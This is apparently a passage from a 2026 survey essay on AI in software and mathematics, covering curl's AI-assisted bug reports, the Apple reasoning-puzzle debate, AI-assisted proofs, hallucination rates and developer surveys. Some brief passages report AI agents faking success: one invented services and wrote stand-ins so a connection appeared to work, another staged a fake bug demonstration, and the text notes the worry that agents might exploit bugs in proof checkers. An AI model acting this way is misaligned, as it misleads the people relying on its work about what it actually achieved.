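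Since 26 October curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. Attackers can now read about these flaws before a fix is out, which Stenberg regrets, but so can anyone who wants to help. He expects more people to share the work on each report, though he doesn't expect the work itself to shrink. The early signs are encouraging. According to his weekly email of 21 November, curl had already merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, a record, and five of the 14 authors with at least ten changes were newcomers. He thinks AI gave many of the new contributors the help and confidence they needed. AI also gives him more pull requests to review. When another 25 findings arrived from Anthropic's scanner in the first week of December, the team postponed them all until after its next release, according to his email of 5 December.

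### Slop as a tragedy of the commons

Stenberg describes one project from the inside. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed complaints from many programmers in 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts. They labelled the posts using 15 codes for recurring themes. Fourteen of the codes fall into three groups, and the other marks sarcasm, which appeared in 155 posts.

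The first group, "review friction", covers the work of checking, lost trust between colleagues, and attempts to limit both. One team of six reviewers reported getting 30 pull requests a day. Another reviewer felt like the "first human being to ever lay eyes on this code", and others complained that the sender was using them to find out what to ask the AI next. The second group, "quality degradation", covers damage to programs, documentation and programmers' own skills. In one example, an agent invented outside services and then wrote stand-ins for them, so the connection appeared to work. The third group, "forces and consequences", covers the pressures behind these problems, such as managers who impose AI tools and job-seekers who want an impressive GitHub profile, and the effects on jobs and pride in the craft.

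Baltes and colleagues describe slop as a tragedy of the commons. In the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 version, herders share a pasture, and each adds animals because he keeps all the gain while everyone shares the damage to the grass. With slop, the shared resource is reviewers' attention. The comparison fits the bounty hunters of 2025 well but curl in late 2026 less well, because a correct report takes up the maintainers' attention while also making curl safer for everyone who depends on it.

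The study's main limit is its sample. The researchers searched for the exact phrase "AI slop", which people mostly use when they are already annoyed, and dropped one thread because it was about using AI successfully. The results therefore show the range of complaints but not how common they are among programmers. The most frequent code, for incentives and other structural pressures, appeared in 26% of the coded posts, which doesn't mean 26% of programmers hold this view. The posts also date from September 2025 or earlier, before the change that Stenberg noticed in the spring.

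Claude Code assigned the labels, and one of the researchers then checked every one and changed 234 of them. The people who complained wanted this kind of arrangement, in which the person who uses the AI also checks its output.

### Bans, disclosure and responsibility

Projects have tried several ways to make senders do more of the work. In April 2024, Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned contributions made with the help of AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that imitates one computer on another, banned them in June 2025, mainly over copyright. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the project doubted that anyone could do so for a model's output. It still allowed AI for research or debugging, as long as none of the output went into the contribution.

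Fedora, another version of Linux, instead decided in October 2025 to allow AI contributions. It made contributors fully responsible for what they submit and required them to disclose when a significant part comes unchanged from an AI tool. The responsibility rule matches a norm that was popular in the posts Baltes and colleagues studied, where one programmer said, "It's not AI's code, it's my code".

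A ban is easy to state and spares reviewers from arguing about quality, but it depends on contributors' honesty, since nobody can reliably prove that a model wrote a piece of code. Disclosure rules also depend on honesty, and may bring honest contributors more suspicion than dishonest ones. Making contributors responsible for what they send is fairer, though a maintainer often has to read the code before discovering that the contributor doesn't understand it. Bans also work only for contributions that a project is free to refuse. Gentoo can do without a piece of code, but a project that refuses a report of a real security flaw remains vulnerable.

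curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* offers no rewards and asks people to explain problems briefly in their own "human voice" instead of pasting in long AI-generated text. In October the project also cut the number of pull requests that one person may have open at a time to two, after a steep rise in AI-assisted ones of uneven quality. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October, this applies whether or not the contributor uses AI. Such a quota suits a problem of the commons, because it limits how much attention anyone can use and nobody has to work out who used a model. Its drawback is that it also slows down the best contributors.

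### Whether maintainers gain or lose

The figures from curl cover reports and fixes but not hours, so they can't show whether the fixes are worth the maintainers' time. A better study would ask maintainers in a few hundred projects to log the time they spend on each report and pull request, including those they reject, and the planned work they put off as a result. The projects should be chosen at random, because most open-source projects have a single maintainer, often working in spare time, while curl has an experienced security team and a founder who works on it full time.

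The researchers would also have to estimate how much the projects benefit. For each vulnerability, they would record how severe it was and whether real programs use the code in a way that exposes it. Finding an obscure flaw that nobody else would ever have found does little good. But attackers can use the same tools, so a criminal might soon have found the flaw that a friendly researcher finds today. For pull requests, the researchers could compare the hours that maintainers spend on newcomers with the work those newcomers do over the following year or two. If most of curl's new contributors stay and start reviewing other people's changes, the project will have gained reviewers as well as extra work from AI.

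To test the rules, GitHub could offer a quota to projects that want one and draw lots to decide which get it first. If projects with the quota spent fewer hours on review than those still waiting and fixed as many serious bugs, the quota would have kept out mainly low-value work. If serious bugs stayed open longer, the quota would have done users some harm.

Such a study might well find that users gain while maintainers lose, which seems to be roughly what happened at curl in 2026. If so, the obvious remedy would be for some of those who benefit to pay. Stenberg has asked the companies that build curl into their products to fund more developers, but he doesn't expect much to change.

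## Whether language models can reason reliably and find new results

The curl team has to check every report because a model that can find real flaws can also make up false ones. People were already arguing about how far to trust a model's reasoning without such checks, and in 2025 much of that argument was about a few old puzzles.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of "reasoning models", which are language models that write out long working before they answer. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests because the answers may have been in the models' training data, so they used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. A program checked every move.

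The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The player must move all the smaller disks off the largest one, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other puzzles involve swapping checkers along a line and rearranging stacks of blocks.

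The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's success rate fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached this size, the models also wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Even when given the correct procedure, they failed at about the same point.

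*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) recounts how critics of AI seized on the study as proof that the models were stochastic parrots.

### The replies and what survives

One reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen first objected that the full answers were too long for the output limit. A model produces text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and Apple allowed at most 64,000 of them. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, so listing the moves for 15 disks would take about 328,000 tokens.

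The table gives the length of a full answer for several sizes. It also gives the chance that a model makes no mistakes if it gets each move right 99% or 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | No mistakes, at 99% per move | No mistakes, at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
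| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost none | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost none | Almost none |

The limit on length explains why models failed with 13 disks or more, but not why they failed with eight. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that the models stopped early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues point out in their revised paper that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around the 40th of 255, and stopping early does not explain an illegal move.

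The second objection was more damaging. With a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple had marked models as failing when they didn't solve these versions. The revised paper drops them, along with the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. It says only that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" from six pairs, and adds that the models already did badly with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

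Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the rules allow far fewer routes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, which ruled out the length of the answer as the obstacle, but the model still failed at around eight disks.

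Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who asks a student to solve an integral isn't testing the student's software. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to study how a model reasons unaided, but as with Marcus's multiplication example, it matters little to someone using a coding agent.

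*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reproduced the collapse and attributed it to an accumulation of small random errors rather than to a failure of reasoning. The table shows how this could happen. A model that is right 99% of the time would usually solve the puzzle with five disks but rarely with eight. One of Apple's results fits this explanation badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, whereas a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same point in both.

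If the errors are mostly small and random, checking each step should remove them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, by splitting the job into single moves and choosing each by a vote among the model's repeated answers. Newer models still need such precautions. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, and again describes performance collapsing sharply as solutions get longer.

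Apple's evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The models of 2025 could not carry out a long, exact procedure by themselves, even one they could state correctly. Anyone who needs such a procedure done is better off asking the model for a program or checking its steps.

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten of them that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

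Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025). His site lists a problem as open if he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions. Weil deleted his post. In *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math*, Ha (2025) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as saying "this is embarrassing", along with a ruder remark by Yann LeCun.

Sceptics still cite the episode, with good reason, as an example of overselling by a senior person who should have known what "open" meant. Olson (2025) went further in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, writing that the model had scraped answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But GPT-5 had found references, according to Bloom's correction, and Weil presented them as discoveries.

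Enthusiasts cite the same episode because the search was useful. The model found ten solutions that the man who maintains the list had missed, some of them presumably in papers that never mention Erdős. Both readings are correct, because the critical one concerns only what the company said about the model's work.

### The proofs of 2026

Seven months after Weil's post, an OpenAI model did solve an open Erdős problem by disproving the unit distance conjecture. Erdős thought that among *n* points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls the disproof the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

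In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine counts 377 and says most came from a single prompt.

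OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture that month, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). This 1991 conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus, and it implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, and mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only the year before.

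On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI, within hours of each other, released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, the determinant still mixes plus and minus signs, while the permanent has only plus signs. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly. Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

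Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved that a calculation built from additions and multiplications needs at least about exp(*c*·(log *n*)^(4/3)) of these operations for an *n*-by-*n* table, where *c* is a positive constant. OpenAI proved the same formula with 5/4 in place of 4/3. No polynomial number of operations is enough, because *n*^*k* equals exp(*k*·log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows *k*·log *n* however large *k* is. The best known method takes about 2^*n* operations, which is far more than the proven minimum, so the number actually needed is still unknown.

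Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found by working with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that a formula for estimating how many prime numbers lie below a given limit is never wrong by much more than the square root of that limit. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters in a survey gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of the year.

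Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already written it in Lean's standard library. They then ran the proof through several independent checking programs.

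One of the checkers was new. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that he built it, along with a proof that it was correct, after AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such programs. People worried that an agent might exploit a bug in a checker instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has never seen an agent try this unless asked to, but the worry was sensible, because Luu's agent had staged a fake demonstration of a bug.

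Alpöge did much of the work on the Riemann proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is strong evidence that a model can contribute to a new result, but it is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than OpenAI's single-prompt results.

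### How mathematicians and theorists responded

In September 2025, Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that GPT-5 could help a researcher who was stuck, but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fourteen months later, he was explaining the companies' proofs of VP ≠ VNP to his readers and had lost patience with what he calls "AI denial". He expected people to declare the proofs false over trifles such as unused lines of Lean code, and said he would listen only to experts with a real technical objection.

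Aaronson also reported that three computer scientists had found a faster way to compute a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network. The problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson's wife had spent about two years on it. The three wrote that their main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they then verified and simplified the argument.

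The theorists disagree about whether P versus NP will be settled soon. This is the most famous open question in their field, and it asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nearly all of them expect the answer to be no. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called VP ≠ VNP "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in a November post titled *VP ≠ VNP*. But in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026) he said he sees no good approach to P versus NP, and he stands by his old prediction that he won't live to see a proof "by man or machine". Varun Kanade of Oxford was also cautious, telling New Scientist that P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

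Mathematicians find the proofs harder to understand than to believe. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his and gave up after more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Hardly anyone doubted that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so mathematicians had wanted a proof largely for the new ideas it would have to contain, and they may need years to extract them.

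STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each may submit at most five papers, and an author must explain each paper in a video. The committee also publishes submissions with their authors' names. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions each, and by November the public list for 2027 had 1,665. The limit resembles curl's quota on open pull requests. The video tests whether an author understands the work, which a Lean certificate can't show.

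Some sceptics no longer dispute that the models can find new mathematics, and object instead to their cost and the priorities behind them. A commenter under Aaronson's post asked sarcastically who would have thought that spending trillions of dollars and much of the industrial world's energy would produce great results, and wondered whether a long-lasting phone battery would be next.

### Simple questions that still go wrong

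The day after Anthropic and OpenAI released their VP ≠ VNP proofs, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must look at a picture and count how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

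The questions come in 136 families of four, with the same task but different wording, names or layout. Each model answered every question six times without tools. The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

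| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, mathematics and procedures | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |

Some drop is inevitable on the stricter measure, which counts a question as failed if any of 16 tries is wrong. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, a single-try score of 97.8% would give only about 70% on this measure. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Asking that model again is therefore a poor way to catch its mistakes, though it works better with weaker models, whose answers vary more.

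Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. Extra working did little to prevent these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon did less working, its score on mathematics and procedures fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its vision score fell by only three points. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or missed an altered detail and answered the familiar version of the question. Marcus has complained of this fault for years, and it persists, though it now accounts for a small part of the errors.

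The scores don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of the models they tried while writing the test had got it wrong. People also make mistakes on these questions. Volunteers answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time, after the researchers had discarded questions that more than one volunteer in four got wrong. The volunteers also didn't have to get 16 in a row right. They were worst at mathematics and logic, where the models are strongest, so a person's sense of what is hard is a bad guide to where a model needs checking.

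### Guessing

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer or make something up. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models make something up with a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

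These percentages are shares of the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose one model knows the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest. It gives 88 answers, of which about 18, or one in five, are wrong. Another knows only 50 answers but guesses wrongly on 4% of the rest, so it gives 52 answers and about two are wrong. The first model knows more, but someone who can't check the answers may be better off with the second.

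GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest guessing rate of these four models, yet it was the most consistent of all on *Humanity's First Exam*. A model that is reliable at simple tasks can evidently still guess often when it should decline to answer. Users also can't count on a warning when a model is wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative on 7% of the questions they got wrong, Google's on 14% and Anthropic's on 39%.

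### How both sides can be right

A model searching for a proof needs only one successful attempt. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one proof, and the proof checker Lean can identify it. But a model that gets 99% of steps right has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake over 300 unchecked steps. An enthusiast who describes the proof and a sceptic who describes the mistake may both be reporting accurately, even about the same model.

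The proofs were not just luck. Many more attempts would not have helped a model that had no chance of finding the argument, and most of OpenAI's October results reportedly took one prompt. Success has come fastest in mathematics because a wrong attempt there wastes only computing time. In most other work, a wrong attempt does more harm and is harder to detect. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine, for instance, may have no way to check the answer.

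Williams suggests that models may come to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding plan can't be formally checked in Lean the way a proof can, and the couple can't hold the wedding 300 times and keep the best one.

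## What developers do with AI and what they say about it online

In surveys, most programmers say they use AI tools and most say they like them, but few say they would rely on them for an important decision. The online argument can make it seem as if programmers either let agents write everything or refuse to use them.

### Use rose while opinion worsened

The best-known record comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's technical questions. Its annual developer survey has included questions about AI since 2023. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) covers the answers up to 2025. TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow* adds the share of favourable answers for 2023, and Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) adds the figures for distrust. The last row comes from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey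 2026* (2026).

| Year | Use AI tools | View them favourably | View them unfavourably | Distrust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | – | – |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 6% | 31% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 20% | 46% |
| 2026 | Question changed | 62% | 22% | Question changed |

Erin Yepis, an analyst at Stack Overflow, told TechRepublic that she had not expected developers' opinion of AI tools to fall in 2025. In the same article, TechRepublic wrote that 84% of developers "now use" AI tools, but that figure includes people who were only planning to use them.

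Some of the fall in trust may be due to the neutral answer Stack Overflow added to its questionnaire in 2025. But that option should have drawn people away from both trust and distrust, so it can't easily explain why distrust rose by 15 percentage points. Experience with the tools is a more likely cause. In 2025, 45% of respondents complained that debugging AI-written code took a lot of time. Yet 69% of those who had used agents at work said the agents had made them more productive, so many people evidently found the tools both useful and annoying.

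Agents have since spread quickly. In 2025, 31% of respondents used them, and in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026, 59% did.

### The 2026 survey

The 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses, though only 14,428 people answered the question about their attitude to AI. The favourable share rose from 59.7% in 2025 to 62.0%, and the unfavourable share from 20.4% to 21.5%. Stack Overflow writes that greater use has brought "increased favor". A safer conclusion is that opinion stopped falling, because both changes are small and the 2025 survey had over 49,000 respondents, so a different mix of people could have produced them.

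Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them every day. Among these daily users, 71% had at least a somewhat positive view of AI, and the other 29% were neutral, negative or unsure. A developer can use a tool like Claude Code every day and complain about it online without being inconsistent.

Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025 and 2026 are hard to compare, because respondents rated their trust on a scale in 2025 and chose the statement that fitted them best in 2026. Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents in 2026 had some level of trust in AI's output, which it calls "a huge increase from 31% last year".

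| Statement | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the first four rows. Someone who trusts AI only after checking its work might well have ticked "somewhat distrust" a year earlier, so these numbers can't show whether trust rose. They are better evidence of how much independence developers would give the tools. Only about one in fifteen would trust them with important decisions. Most developers, including many who use AI for hours a day, agree with sceptics that nobody should rely on unchecked output.

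The question about use also changed, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). The survey used to ask whether people used AI in their "development process", and now asks about their "role at work" and lets them tick kinds of tool. The survey also no longer asks whether respondents are developers by profession, so Our World in Data had to use people who said creating code was a primary part of their job instead. Figures for 2026 are therefore not directly comparable with earlier ones.

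The respondents are not a random sample either. Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they were visiting the site less for simple questions. If the programmers who rely most on AI have stopped visiting, the survey may understate enthusiasm for it. Surveys about AI have the opposite problem. According to the introduction to the 2026 State of Web Dev AI survey, reproduced in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, the 7,258 respondents probably include too many developers who already use AI and care about it.

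### Staff, managers and power

Opinion of AI depends on rank as well as on use. In August 2026, Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers anonymously, published an analysis of reviews that mention AI. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) explains that Glassdoor counted a mention as positive if it appeared under a review's "pros" and negative if it appeared under the "cons". In 2026, 43% of the comments were positive, 53% negative and the rest mixed.

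Company leaders were the most favourable group, with 67% of their comments positive, and insurance claims adjusters were the least favourable, with 98% negative, according to Allwork.Space's *Workers Are Turning Against AI At Work, Especially Women* (2026). The journalist Brian Merchant argues in *Why office workers are turning against AI* (2026) that the difference is a matter of power. He writes that people like AI at work if they can decide when to use it and feel safe from replacement and surveillance. He adds that bosses are held less accountable for their mistakes. An executive who sends out a memo containing an AI's error may only be embarrassed, but an accountant who files a wrong figure may be disciplined.

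The best evidence for this view comes from *Positional Technology* (2026), by Keum and Wang of Columbia Business School. It uses more than 12 million Glassdoor reviews, which give the writer's job title, to compare people in the same firm, year and occupation. Senior people's greater enthusiasm therefore can't be explained by their working in different industries or at more successful companies. Senior staff mentioned AI more often and more favourably, and connected it with business strategy and productivity. Junior staff connected it with their skills, careers and relationships at work. Differences in rank explained at least as much of the variation in how often people mentioned AI as differences in how far AI could do the tasks of their occupation.

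Keum and Wang think seniority matters because senior people decide how a company uses AI and collect most of the gains, while their juniors risk losing work to it. They don't claim to have proved this. Senior and junior people with the same occupation also do different tasks, and a director who mostly summarises documents may have had better results from AI than an analyst who has to get the numbers right.

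Merchant's claim that workers like AI less the more they are exposed to it goes beyond the evidence. Allwork.Space reports that people in the most exposed occupations were somewhat more positive than those in some less exposed ones. Merchant himself describes Glassdoor's chart as showing that software engineers, most of whom are not bosses, were more positive than negative. Power at work also seems unlikely to explain why 42% of comments by Generation Z men were positive but only 21% of those by Generation Z women, since few people of that age are bosses. Glassdoor found that differences in occupation and industry did not explain that gap either.

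The long-term decline, from 81% positive in 2019, is large, but the people who mentioned AI then probably worked mostly at companies that were proud of building it. The change in the past year still surprised Glassdoor. The number of reviews mentioning AI more than tripled, and Glassdoor's *Worklife Trends 2026 midyear check in* (2026) calls the company's earlier view of workers' reactions "too sanguine".

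Glassdoor's analysis is a poor measure of whether the tools are useful, because the negative comments cover many different complaints. Of the detailed criticisms that Merchant quotes, 20% concerned replacement, which is a worry only if the tools work or managers believe they do. Another 14% concerned being forced to use AI. The criticism closest to "oversold", that employers had unrealistic expectations of AI, accounted for 8%, slightly less than the 9% that said the company was moving too slowly on AI. The positive comments are just as mixed. The largest group, 44%, praised the company for benefiting from the AI boom, which a salesperson at a chipmaker could do without ever using a chatbot.

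### What people post

The angriest discussion of AI takes place in communities formed to argue about it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from ChatGPT's release to June 2026. Fifteen of the communities oppose AI, four support it, two are for debating it, and the other four are large general forums such as those for ChatGPT and OpenAI. After removing deleted and nearly empty posts, they used a language model to label each remaining post as toxic or not. They defined a toxic post as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to be likely to make someone leave the discussion.

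In the communities devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general communities. Those devoted to the conflict supplied 19% of the labelled posts but 62% of the toxic ones. The toxic share was 35.6% on the pro-AI side and 29.1% on the anti-AI side, but communities on each side varied so much that this difference could be due to chance.

The targets of toxic posts differed more clearly. In pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. In anti-AI communities, 46.5% attacked people who support it, and many of the rest attacked AI systems and companies. In the general forums, about two-thirds attacked systems and companies. Much of the hostility in the pro- and anti-AI communities is therefore aimed at people and has little to do with whether a given tool works.

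Among 766 posts that people had also judged, 27% of those the model called toxic were not, and it missed 21% of those that were. These errors largely cancel out. For every 100 posts the model labelled toxic, people would have labelled about 92 toxic in the same set, a gap too small to account for a sixfold difference. But forums with names like "ArtistHate" and "ShitAIBrosSay" would be expected to be ruder than a forum for asking about ChatGPT. The study also covers only the posts that start a discussion, not the comments below them, where most arguments happen.

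Many of these people are arguing about art, which is a more serious limitation when applying the study to the dispute over coding tools. One community, "DefendingAIArt", supplied 94% of the pro-AI posts that Zhang and colleagues labelled. Illustrators who find imitations of their style for sale have different grievances from programmers who dislike reviewing an agent's code. The study is evidence of how people argue about AI in general, and programmers read those arguments too, but it doesn't show that programmers talk to one another this way.

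Programmers make very different complaints in the public issue tracker for Visual Studio Code, a Microsoft editor that many of them use. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues, 2026) covers reports and requests posted there between January 2021 and June 2026. Those containing AI-related keywords rose from 3,168 in 2024 to 20,278 in 2025, after Microsoft built agents into the editor, though many mentioned AI only in passing. The researchers sorted a sample of 169 by theme. About half were about fixing bugs, and another fifth were about productivity and workflow. People wrote that the agent had failed to run, that the chat had stopped responding, or that they had trouble with signing in or billing. Four of the 169 (2.4%) were about invented output, and one was about licensing.

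Programmers may still worry about invented answers or the use of their code for training without saying so in an issue tracker, which is for telling a manufacturer what to repair. Microsoft can fix a broken sign-in page, but a programmer who thinks Copilot was built on stolen code would gain little by reporting that as a bug, and one who refuses to use Copilot won't have any bugs to report. The percentages are also approximate, because one researcher classified the sample with help from an AI. Still, the researchers' filter identified about 25,000 of the reports and requests as being about AI. If the sample is typical, roughly 12,000 of those concerned faults, which people rarely report in a product they consider worthless.

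Hacker News has both enthusiastic and sceptical discussions of AI, and its moderator has remarked that each side thinks the site is against it. A 1985 study by Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found the same reaction among pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students. Both groups watched the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut, and each thought the reports favoured the other side. People notice and remember the remarks that annoy them, so an enthusiast may conclude that programmers online are hostile to AI, while a sceptic may conclude that they have all been taken in. These impressions are weak evidence of what people post, and even weaker evidence of what programmers who never post think.

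### Who comments

The simplest explanation for the gap between surveys and forums is that people with strong feelings write more. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 31.6% of respondents had a very favourable view of AI and 6.9% a very unfavourable one. Among a thousand developers in those proportions, 316 would be very favourable and 69 very unfavourable. If the 316 each posted about AI once a month, the 69 each posted five times, and the 615 with milder views didn't post, readers would see 316 enthusiastic posts and 345 hostile ones. The forum would look about evenly divided, even though enthusiasts outnumbered opponents by more than four to one.

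The posting rates in this example are invented. Toxic posts are concentrated in a few Reddit communities, which fits the explanation, but most people in those communities do not answer Stack Overflow's survey. To measure the effect, researchers would have to survey programmers and, with their permission, read the same people's online posts.

### Old versions and different tasks

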